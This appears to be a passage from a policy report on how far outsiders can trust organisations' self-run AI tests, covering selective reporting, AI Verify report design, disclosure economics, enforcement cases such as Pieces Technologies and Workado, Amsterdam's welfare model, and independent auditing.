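A signed result or a zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was worth running. South and colleagues write that a zero-knowledge proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A hospital could obtain a valid proof that its summariser does well on general knowledge questions, but that wouldn't show patients how well it handles polyp sizes. Both methods would also certify a score even if the answer key contained mistakes.

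It also does not show that the organisation ran only one test. Suppose a hospital's summariser is right 94% of the time and has to score 97% on 200 reports. It has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the hospital tests it on 20 different samples of 200 reports, it has a 57% chance of passing at least once. The hospital could then publish that result with a genuine signature. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found a similar practice, in which one leading AI developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best.

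A public log helps only if it includes every run, and even then a company can rehearse on an ordinary computer first. To prevent this, someone else has to hold the test questions. For example, an outside body could keep a set of patient reports secret, send it only into an enclave, and log every attempt whatever the score. The hospital then couldn't practise on those reports or hide a failure, but the outside body would have most of the control and the test would hardly be self-run.

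## Turning test results into a report

Outsiders usually learn about a self-run test from a report the deployer wrote or generated. They see the results the deployer chose to include, in the form it chose. With the AI Verify toolkit for predictive models, the deployer can make these choices before running any tests.

### Laying out the page first

In the toolkit's original version, users lay out the report first, and the charts they choose determine which tests the toolkit runs. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the layout also determines which process checks they have to complete.

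This saves work, because a company has to give the toolkit only the files and settings those tests need. The company can also fit the report to its readers, with a few charts for its board and the full set for a regulator. Its developers can run the tests while compliance staff answer the checklist.

A bank that suspects its credit model treats women badly can leave out the fairness chart in a report it designs itself, and readers may not notice the omission. The AI Verify Foundation's standard template for classification models makes this harder. According to *7 provide test args*, a page of the Foundation's user guide, the template requires fairness, robustness and explainability tests, as well as the checklists for all 11 principles. Readers should therefore ask whether the company used the standard template or designed its own report.

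Version 2.0 of the toolkit still lets users start with the report, but they can now start with the tests instead. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Getting Started*, the user uploads the data and the model, runs tests, saves the results, and then picks which saved results go into the report. This lets engineers reuse a result in several reports, but it is worse for readers because the company can look at every result before deciding what to show. Laying out the report first was only a weak protection, since a company could always discard a bad report and lay out a new one. Readers of reports from either version would benefit from knowing how many saved results the company left out.

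Users of version 2.0 can also run some tests outside the toolkit's web portal and upload the results without the model. That helps a company whose model can't leave a secure system. But the software that produces the report hasn't run these tests, so readers depend on the company for the figures as well as for the selection.

### What "3 / 3" means

The sample report on ABC Company's mock credit model has a summary page, which is probably the only page many readers would look at. Under "Tests successfully run" it shows "3 / 3", with no tests failed or skipped. This means only that three programs ran to the end, though a hurried reader could take it for a perfect score. The model was no more accurate than a coin toss, and a model that got every applicant wrong could also have received "3 / 3".

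The count of skipped tests is more useful because it would show when a company used the template but skipped the fairness test, though probably not when a company left that test out of its report entirely. The total of three matches the three tests in the template, so a custom report with one test would presumably show "1 / 1".

The page also summarises 85 process checks, of which the company answered 32 "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable". These are placeholders. Within each principle, the answers simply rotate through yes, no and not applicable, so they reveal nothing about how real companies answer. But they do show how easily such a total can mislead:

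| Way of counting | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| All 85 checks | 38% |
| Leaving out the 24 marked "not applicable" | 52% |
| The same, after relabelling ten "no" answers as "not applicable" | 63% |

The company could get from 52% to 63% without improving anything. The report's inner pages make this trick less effective because they list "not applicable" items with "no" items as criteria the company did not fully implement, but a reader who stops at the summary page won't see that list.

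### What stands behind a "yes"

The AI Verify Foundation's *8. Complete Process Checklist* defines "yes" as meaning that the company has implemented the criterion and has documentary evidence. The company decides whether its evidence is good enough. The report gives the type of document, such as an internal policy, and any explanation the company typed in, but the document itself stays with the company.

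A "yes" can also cover work of very different quality. One check is whether companies that use someone else's model have assessed the vendor's accuracy claim. The Michigan hospital that tested Epic's sepsis model on more than 38,000 hospitalisations could answer "yes", but so could a hospital that had tried it on ten patients. Either could answer "yes" even if it found the vendor's claim to be false. In the total, publishing a privacy policy counts as much as monitoring a system for bias throughout its life.

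Outsiders can still check some answers. If a company claims to have a privacy policy on its website and the website has none, its other answers deserve less trust. Some checks also appear twice. The sample report contains the same question about data quality under reproducibility and data governance, and ABC Company answers "no" the first time and "yes" the second. The company also gives two answers about a record of where its data came from, "not applicable" in one place and "no" in another. The answers are placeholders, so the contradictions are harmless, but the toolkit printed them without a warning and might do the same for a real company.

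The checklist has grown since 2023. The framework PDF that the AI Verify Foundation released in May 2025 has 107 process checks and five technical tests. The Foundation's website lists 106 process checks and divides them differently among the principles, while the toolkit for predictive models still uses the original 85. New checks cover whether a company tells users about incidents and whether outsiders can report harm. An older check about informing users of a system's accuracy and limitations now calls for public reporting, which can include red-teaming results. A company that says it has "completed the AI Verify checklist" should therefore say which version, and readers shouldn't compare percentages from different versions.

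### No pass, no fail and no editing

The toolkit gives no overall verdict ("no pass or fail"; AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Primer*, 2023). This is sensible because a single grade would have to combine unlike things. A company with 84 "yes" answers could get an excellent grade even if its one "no" concerned bias in a hiring tool.

The drawback is that the company judges its own results. On fairness, the sample report recommends no further action if the company considers the gap between groups negligible and acceptable. A reader may disagree but has no pass mark to check the result against.

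The Foundation allows only unmodified reports to be called AI Verify Reports, which gives readers some protection. The sample report includes the unwelcome statement that the model "may not be robust", and a company that deleted it could no longer call what remained an AI Verify Report. The rule therefore protects the figures, the standard warnings and the Foundation's reputation.

The rule doesn't cover anything that happens before the toolkit generates the report. The company can choose easy test data, answer the checklist generously, or abandon a bad run and start again, and the report will still be unmodified. Breaches are also hard to detect because the toolkit exports the report as a PDF, which people can edit. If companies had to lodge a copy with the Foundation on the day they generated the report, readers could compare that copy with the one they were given.

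### Reporting the best of ten

An organisation can pass a test by luck if it repeats the test and publishes only the best result. If an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing each of ten versions of a test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The effect on readers depends on how many good systems there are. Suppose half of 1,000 systems are inadequate, and that a good system passes any one version of a test 90% of the time and an inadequate one 5% of the time. If each company runs one version, 450 good systems and 25 inadequate ones pass, so about 5% of the passes belong to inadequate systems. If each company runs ten versions and reports the best result, practically all 500 good systems can report a pass, but so can about 200 inadequate ones. Inadequate systems then account for 29% of the passes, although each report looks the same as before.

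A reader who knows about all ten versions can allow for them by applying a stricter pass mark. If an inadequate system would reach that mark by luck only 0.5% of the time, ten attempts bring the chance of a lucky pass back to about 5%. The 40% figure assumes that the versions are independent, and extra versions that share many cases would add less to the chance of a lucky pass.

A team that fails a test, repairs the system and tests it again on new cases is using the test properly. But unless the team reports the failed run and the repair, readers cannot tell this apart from running the test ten times and reporting only the best result.

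### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

Readers might protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a company leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a model in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. The economist Sanford Grossman made a similar argument that year.

Suppose four companies have tested their systems and found accuracies of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Buyers know that all four have results, but not which company has which.

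1. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 85%, for every system. The companies with 90% and 100% look worse than they are, so they publish.
2. Buyers now know that the silent companies have 70% and 80%, and assume 75% for both. The company with 80% therefore publishes too.
3. Only the company with 70% is left. Its silence reveals its result.

If this worked in practice, nobody would need to force companies to publish their results. But it works only if buyers know the results exist, publishing costs little, and companies can't lie about the figures.

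The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens if the first condition fails. Suppose the example also includes four companies that have never tested their systems, whose true accuracies also average 85%, and buyers can't tell which companies have tested. The companies with 90% and 100% still publish. The four untested companies and those with 70% and 80% stay silent, and their average accuracy is (4 × 85 + 70 + 80) / 6, or about 82%. The company with 80% now does better by staying silent. The company with 70% gains about 12 points in buyers' estimates because they can't distinguish it from a company that never tested.

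Organisations can also hide bad results when outsiders know that tests are sometimes inconclusive. In an example in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test sometimes gives no clear answer. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Small tests of AI systems are often inconclusive, as the confidence intervals for 50 or 200 cases showed.

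For self-run AI tests, Dye's argument is usually more realistic than Milgrom's. Outsiders rarely know what a deployer has tested, and a deployer can have legitimate reasons for silence, such as patients' privacy or a lawyer's advice. Milgrom's argument is somewhat stronger when the deployer uses a toolkit. If a bank publishes AI Verify's explainability and robustness results for a credit model but no fairness result, readers know the bank could have run the missing test with the same software on a file it had already loaded, so they have good reason to be suspicious.

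Compulsory publication would stop companies from withholding results, but, like the fear of lawsuits described earlier, it might discourage them from looking for faults. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) warns that pressure to allow outside scrutiny could lead companies to examine themselves less rigorously. It cites BSA, a software trade association, which argued that companies would do less thorough assessments and find fewer problems if they had to publish their assessments. BSA's members would benefit from keeping results private, but the argument is still plausible.

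A milder rule would require companies to disclose that they ran a test, when they ran it, what they tested and which method they used, but would let them show the results only to a regulator or customer. The American rule for lenders that test themselves, described earlier, already works roughly like this. A bank could then no longer hide that it had tested, and a customer who was refused the results would learn something from the refusal.

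### What developers publish

Recent studies suggest that not publishing safety test results is normal, at least among companies that build AI products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents up to the end of 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine developers had published scores showing how capable their agents were, so capability results were easier to find than safety results.

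The gaps were largest for the products deployers are most likely to buy. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent. They found no information for 66% of the entries on business platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. Certificates of compliance with security standards were much more common than test results. HubSpot, for instance, reports that its Breeze agents underwent penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but gives no method or results.

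These figures count missing information, so some companies may have run tests they didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments. For most of these products, customers therefore can't tell an untested agent from one that did badly in tests, which is the problem Dye described.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined reports on the general-purpose models underneath such products. They compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, and scored each on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant the source reported nothing on the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail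 to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

How they collected sources probably exaggerates this difference. A developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out, but the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study that ignored a topic would not have turned up in the search for it. They also included only outside studies that were peer-reviewed. The scores measure how detailed a description is rather than how sound the test was, so a full description of a badly designed test could earn a 3.

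Changes in reporting over time are better evidence because they compare developers with their own past, and a company that used to publish such information evidently knows how to produce it. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental impact dropped sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

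The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and their answers support both explanations for the silence. One said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Another said their organisation downplays bias in the current political climate. But others said good evaluations did not exist for most of the topics, or that they lacked the staff to run them. Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps are strategic and others reflect real difficulty. A reader can therefore be more suspicious of silence about energy use, which developers used to report, than of silence about privacy, for which reliable methods are scarce.

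Neither study covers hospitals, banks or other deployers. Even less is public about their tests, and IMDA's 2025 pilot didn't ask for any results.

### What an outsider needs to see

A report that an outsider can assess doesn't have to be long. The sample report takes up 71 pages and still leaves out several of the essentials:

| What to state | Why a reader needs it | What the sample report gives |
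|---|---|---|
| The exact version tested, including the vendor's model and the settings, and whether that version is in use | The deployer may have changed the system since | The model's type and file name |
| When the test took place | The result may be out of date | When the company completed the report |
| Every test run, including repeats and abandoned runs | The result may be the best of ten | Three tests, with no count of attempts |
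| Where the test cases came from, how many there were and how the deployer chose them | Easy or unusual cases distort the score | A file name and, for one test, the number of cases |
| The pass marks and the date the deployer set them | The deployer may have chosen the mark after seeing the score | No pass marks |
| The failures, with counts and the most serious examples | A high average can hide a dangerous error | Low scores and a list of process checks the company had not implemented |
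| Who ran the test, who paid for it and who signed the report | Someone has to answer for mistakes and omissions | The company's name |

The sample report is strongest on failures, since it includes a poor accuracy score and the 29 "no" answers, and weakest on pass marks and signatures. The date also needs checking, because the report gives the completion time as 12:03:62, which is not a valid time.

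A deployer could add most of the missing information in one paragraph. The hypothetical hospital whose summariser missed its 97% pass mark might write:

> The hospital set a pass mark of 97% on 20 February. On 24 February it tested version 2.2 of the summariser on 200 reports, and 182 summaries were correct (91%). It then rewrote the instructions to the model. From 3 to 7 March it tested version 2.3 on 200 new reports, drawn at random from all those written in January, and 188 summaries were correct (94%), still below the pass mark. Five of the 12 errors would have delayed a patient's next examination. The hospital ran no other tests of accuracy. Nurses now check every recommendation. The medical director has read the full results and signed this statement.

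The statement that no other tests were run needs a signature because it is the hardest for an outsider to check and the one that rules out running ten tests and reporting only the best. If an unsigned report omits a run, everyone can blame the software or a junior colleague. A medical director who signs a false statement has told a specific lie that an old log file or a former employee could expose.

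## What independent checks have found

A false statement in a test report usually goes undetected unless someone outside the organisation looks for it. Regulators, journalists and researchers have done so in a few cases. The regulators' best-known cases concern what vendors told their customers.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals used it, and the company had counted more than 5.4 million summaries across its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate. Pieces developed these metrics itself,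 as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) notes.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. He alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, Healthcare Dive reports. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the settlement was not financial. The company must either explain in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement runs for five years and that the attorney general can cancel it after one.

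The settlement did not establish the true error rate, but the size of the test needed to support the advertised rate is good reason to doubt it. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. Pieces could have used software to pick out suspicious summaries for people to read, but any error the software missed would have been counted as a success.

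A narrow definition of "severe" could also make the claim true. A hospital might consider an invented drug allergy severe, while a vendor might count only errors that injured someone. The definition is therefore as important as the number to a hospital deciding whether doctors need to check every summary.

### Workado's 98%

The company Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

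According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, someone else had trained the model on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had never tested whether it would do as well on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers usually submit. This could explain the gap, since the 98% figure may have been roughly right for academic abstracts. A deployer makes the same mistake if it repeats a vendor's score without testing the product on its own cases.

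An FTC official said the tool did no better than a coin toss, but that depends on what the 53% measures. The FTC called it the accuracy rate in its announcement, whereas *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* describes it as the share of AI-written texts that the tool recognised. Suppose a test contains 500 texts by AI and 500 by people. A tool that recognises 53% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones gets about 76% of all the texts right, which is much better than a coin toss but far below 98%.

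On 28 August 2025, the FTC approved the final order settling its case against Workado, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. As in Texas, no court ruled on the facts. Workado may not advertise its tool's accuracy unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. Under such a rule, a regulator can ask the company for its test instead of working out the product's accuracy itself.

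### Amsterdam's welfare model before the pilot

Amsterdam is one of the few deployers that let outsiders examine a test that had gone badly. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a job caseworkers had done by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so being wrongly flagged is unpleasant even for people who eventually get their money. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications.

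The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

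In the city's test, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

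The size of the bias depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
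| Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the non-Dutch rate is 29% higher. By the third, the false positive rate, it is 70% higher. The third measure is the relevant one for a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong, whose chance of being flagged was 43.9%. The gap is smaller by the second measure because only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share could be wrongly flagged. By the last measure, the model looks biased against the Dutch.

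To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among people who had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

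If the city had stopped testing here, it could have written an honest and very favourable report. But it seems to have tested the corrected model on the same past applications that had revealed the bias, which made a good result easier to get. It had also corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, and the city had not looked at parents.

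### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In late November the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting company Deloitte.

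A gap of 22% is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. To use invented counts, suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 132 of the 800 women and 108 of the 800 men. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Given that uncertainty, it is understandable that some of the team wanted another year of testing. Stopping was still reasonable, because the model had failed at its main job and the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that it wasn't discriminating.

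The published accounts disagree about how the city ran the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' earlier results with different applicants.

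The city found the bad result itself, and journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* then checked it. The city gave them several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals for each group. The journalists chose what to measure, but they had to trust the city to run the tests properly. They saw no sign that it had altered any numbers. However, the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some of the differences were too large to be rounding errors. This happened even though the city was cooperative and had its own data scientists, so a mismatch in a company's figures isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty.

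Amsterdam's openness also had limits. The city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as "out of use". But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. It omits the pilot's results, so someone relying on the register would think the city had abandoned a fair and effective model.

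Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, dropped a model for flagging possible benefit fraud after journalists reported in November 2024 that it was discriminatory and after the country's data protection authority intervened in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

### Sponsored and independent studies

Single cases can't show whether testers with a stake in the result generally report better scores. Medicine has better evidence on this because researchers have compared thousands of drug trials by who paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of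 earlier reviews.

*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports Cochrane's findings from 48 studies. Researchers whose work was sponsored by industry were more likely to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harm.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be high partly because successful trials attract more citations. They don't prove that sponsors falsify results, since companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising. Companies can also choose the patients, the comparison treatment or the measure of success, much as a deployer can choose its test cases and pass mark.

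Not every review finds a clear difference. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, found that the main result was positive in 47% of industry-funded trials and 37% of unfunded ones. The gap was not statistically significant, but a review with few trials could easily miss a real difference of that size.

Independent studies of medical AI are hard to find. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* reported in 2021 that 64 of 100 commercial products had no peer-reviewed evidence. A later review of products that analyse images of the eye, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, found 131 studies of 36 products. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and 8% compared two or more products directly.

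*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compared studies of software that looks for broken bones on X-rays. In the four industry-funded studies that tested the software by itself, it caught 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in 11 other studies. But it correctly cleared 86% of patients without a fracture, compared with 90% in the other 11.

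The software in the funded studies therefore caught more fractures but also raised more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with fractures, software with the funded studies' rates would catch 188 fractures and raise 112 false alarms. With the other studies' rates, it would catch 178 and raise 80. Adjusting the software to flag more doubtful images could produce the same difference without making it better or worse overall. A vendor that advertised only the 94% detection rate would still mislead buyers. The study groups were small and varied, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

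The source of the test data may matter more than who pays for the test. Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, reviewed 44 studies of similar software for CT scans. The software caught 94% of patients with fractures in tests on data from the developers' own team or hospital, but 85% in tests on data from elsewhere. It correctly cleared almost the same share of patients without fractures, 91% on the developers' data and 92% on data from elsewhere, so a different alert setting is a less likely explanation for the gap.

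The reviewers also found that commercial products caught 77% and non-commercial ones 88%. This comparison is not entirely fair, because every test of a commercial product used outside data, while many of the others used the developers' own. The studies also covered different bones and patients, and only four of the 44 had a low risk of bias in every respect the reviewers examined.

These results are fairly encouraging for deployers that test a bought product on their own cases, because those cases were not part of the data used to develop it. Michigan's researchers tested Epic's sepsis model this way.

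Independent studies don't always contradict vendors. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of four companies' products, classifies 86% of the literature as independent. For newer uses, the most favourable claims often came from manufacturer-sponsored work, while independent comparisons suggested that the products performed about equally well.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

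Hiring an outside tester may not correct the bias in self-testing if the tester depends on the organisation for work. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how serious this problem can be and how much of it better rules can remove.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors need technical degrees, must be recertified every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

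Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
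4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For particulates, a dangerous form of air pollution, the auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

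Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied. But random variation would push readings over the limit about as often as under it, so it can't explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came at least partly from changed incentives and not just from better auditors. The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

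The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% there. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together and added the fourth for every auditor in the new system. Random assignment, which stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and repeat measurements might each achieve little without the other.

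More frequent visits by the regulator were less effective. In a separate part of the experiment, retired officials roughly doubled inspections at each plant, from two to four a year. According to preliminary results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), auditors and officials cited more violations at these plants, but pollution did not fall significantly.

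### What carries over to deployers

A firm that tests a hospital's summariser is in much the same position as Gujarat's ordinary auditors if the hospital chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. Professional qualifications and the threat of punishment were not enough to keep those auditors honest. The firm may be honest, but a reader of its report can't rely on the word "independent" alone.

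Repeating a random share of the tests would be easier for AI than for pollution. Smoke changes within hours, but a second tester can give the same version of a summariser the same 200 patient reports and compare the scores. Repeating a random 20% of a testing firm's jobs would give a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one of five falsified jobs. The deployer would have to keep the tested version and the reports, and the second tester would need access to both.

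A regulator that received many reports could also look for scores that cluster just above the pass mark. Clustering would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating, because engineers who stop improving a system once it passes would produce the same pattern. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements ruled out such an innocent explanation.

Other parts of the experiment apply less well to AI testing. Gujarat had fixed legal limits, standard measuring methods and a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off. Most deployers choose their own pass marks, and often nobody has the power to act on a bad score. Better testing might therefore make reports more accurate without improving the systems.

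The cases also don't show what proportion of deployers' test results are wrong. Regulators tend to pursue striking claims, such as one error in 100,000. Journalists looked at welfare models after earlier scandals, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that Amsterdam gave them access when it was confident that its model was fair. The evidence leaves out deployers that had accurate results and attracted no attention, as well as those that successfully hid bad results. Even in Gujarat, the researchers did not choose plants for repeat measurements under the old system entirely at random, because they gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new one. Estimating how often deployers' results are wrong would require repeating a random sample of their tests.

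Evidence about vendors probably makes deployers look worse than they are. Pieces and Workado earned money from customers who believed their figures. A hospital that overrates its own summariser gets confused doctors, repeated examinations and perhaps a lawsuit, so it has a strong reason to find the errors first.

This reason is weaker when the tool's mistakes mostly hurt other people. If Smart Check wrongly flagged an applicant, that person had to hand over bank statements and wait for money, while the city lost only some of an investigator's time. A bank may never find out that its credit model turned away good customers, or an employer that its software rejected qualified applicants. Deployers in this position can keep using a bad tool with little harm to themselves, so their test results deserve nearly as much suspicion as a vendor's.

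## Who checks the tester

When a bank's credit model wrongly rejects customers, they have good reason to want someone else to check the bank's tests. The checker can be a separate team inside the bank, a testing firm, an accredited firm, a regulator, or an auditor the law requires the bank to hire.

| Checker | Who chooses and pays it | What it sees | Who decides what to publish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
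| Separate internal team | The deployer | Almost everything the deployer has | The deployer | Salaries |
| Hired firm | The deployer | What the contract allows | Normally the deployer | A fee, plus the deployer's staff time |
| Accredited firm | The deployer, from a list | What the contract allows | Normally the deployer | The same, plus any accreditation costs the firm passes on |
| Supervising regulator | The regulator picks its own staff and advisers | What the deployer shares or the regulator can demand | The regulator, within confidentiality rules | Staff time on both sides |
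| Auditor required by law | Usually the deployer | Whatever the law specifies, and otherwise what the two agree | The law may require at least a summary | A regular fee, and fines for skipping it |

The deployer usually picks and pays the checker unless a regulator does the checking. Gujarat's factories also picked and paid their pollution auditors, with the results described earlier.

### Internal teams and hired firms

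An internal team knows the system and can see records that the deployer would not give an outsider. It can also deliver bad news, as Amsterdam's staff did when their own pilot showed that the welfare model had failed. Much depends on whom the team reports to, because a tester will find it hard to fail a chatbot that their manager has promised to launch the next month. Board members who want to know whether their internal team is effective could ask when it last stopped or delayed a launch.

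An outside firm hired to run the tests has seen other organisations' systems, and its staff don't depend on the deployer for promotion. But the deployer can hire a different firm next year, and the deployer usually keeps the report. A reader should therefore ask who picked the test cases and whether the firm could have published a bad result.

Chee reports that ST Engineering, a Singaporean technology and defence group, plans to open a centre in 2027 that will check the software of robots, drones and robotaxis for weaknesses, in addition to the manufacturers' own checks. The centre will be able to examine finished software without the source code, which helps when a manufacturer won't share it. But ST Engineering also makes drones and robots, so some manufacturers may hesitate to send their products to a competitor.

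### Singapore's accreditation programme

A hospital that wants to hire an AI tester has little guidance on whom to choose. The Edge Singapore quotes Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, as saying that deployers ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), the AI Verify Foundation sees two problems: no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and a shortage of specialised testers.

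The Foundation's answer is the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), which Teo announced on 18 May 2026. The Foundation planned to open it in the third quarter but launched it two weeks late, on 14 October. It accredited five firms that day: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what the Foundation assesses:

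- Technical competence: whether the firm can deliver the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit.
- Good standing: a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore.
- Finances: whether the firm is likely to stay in business.
- Operations: whether it has the staff and capacity to do the work.
- Business scope: whether its declared scope matches what it can actually do.

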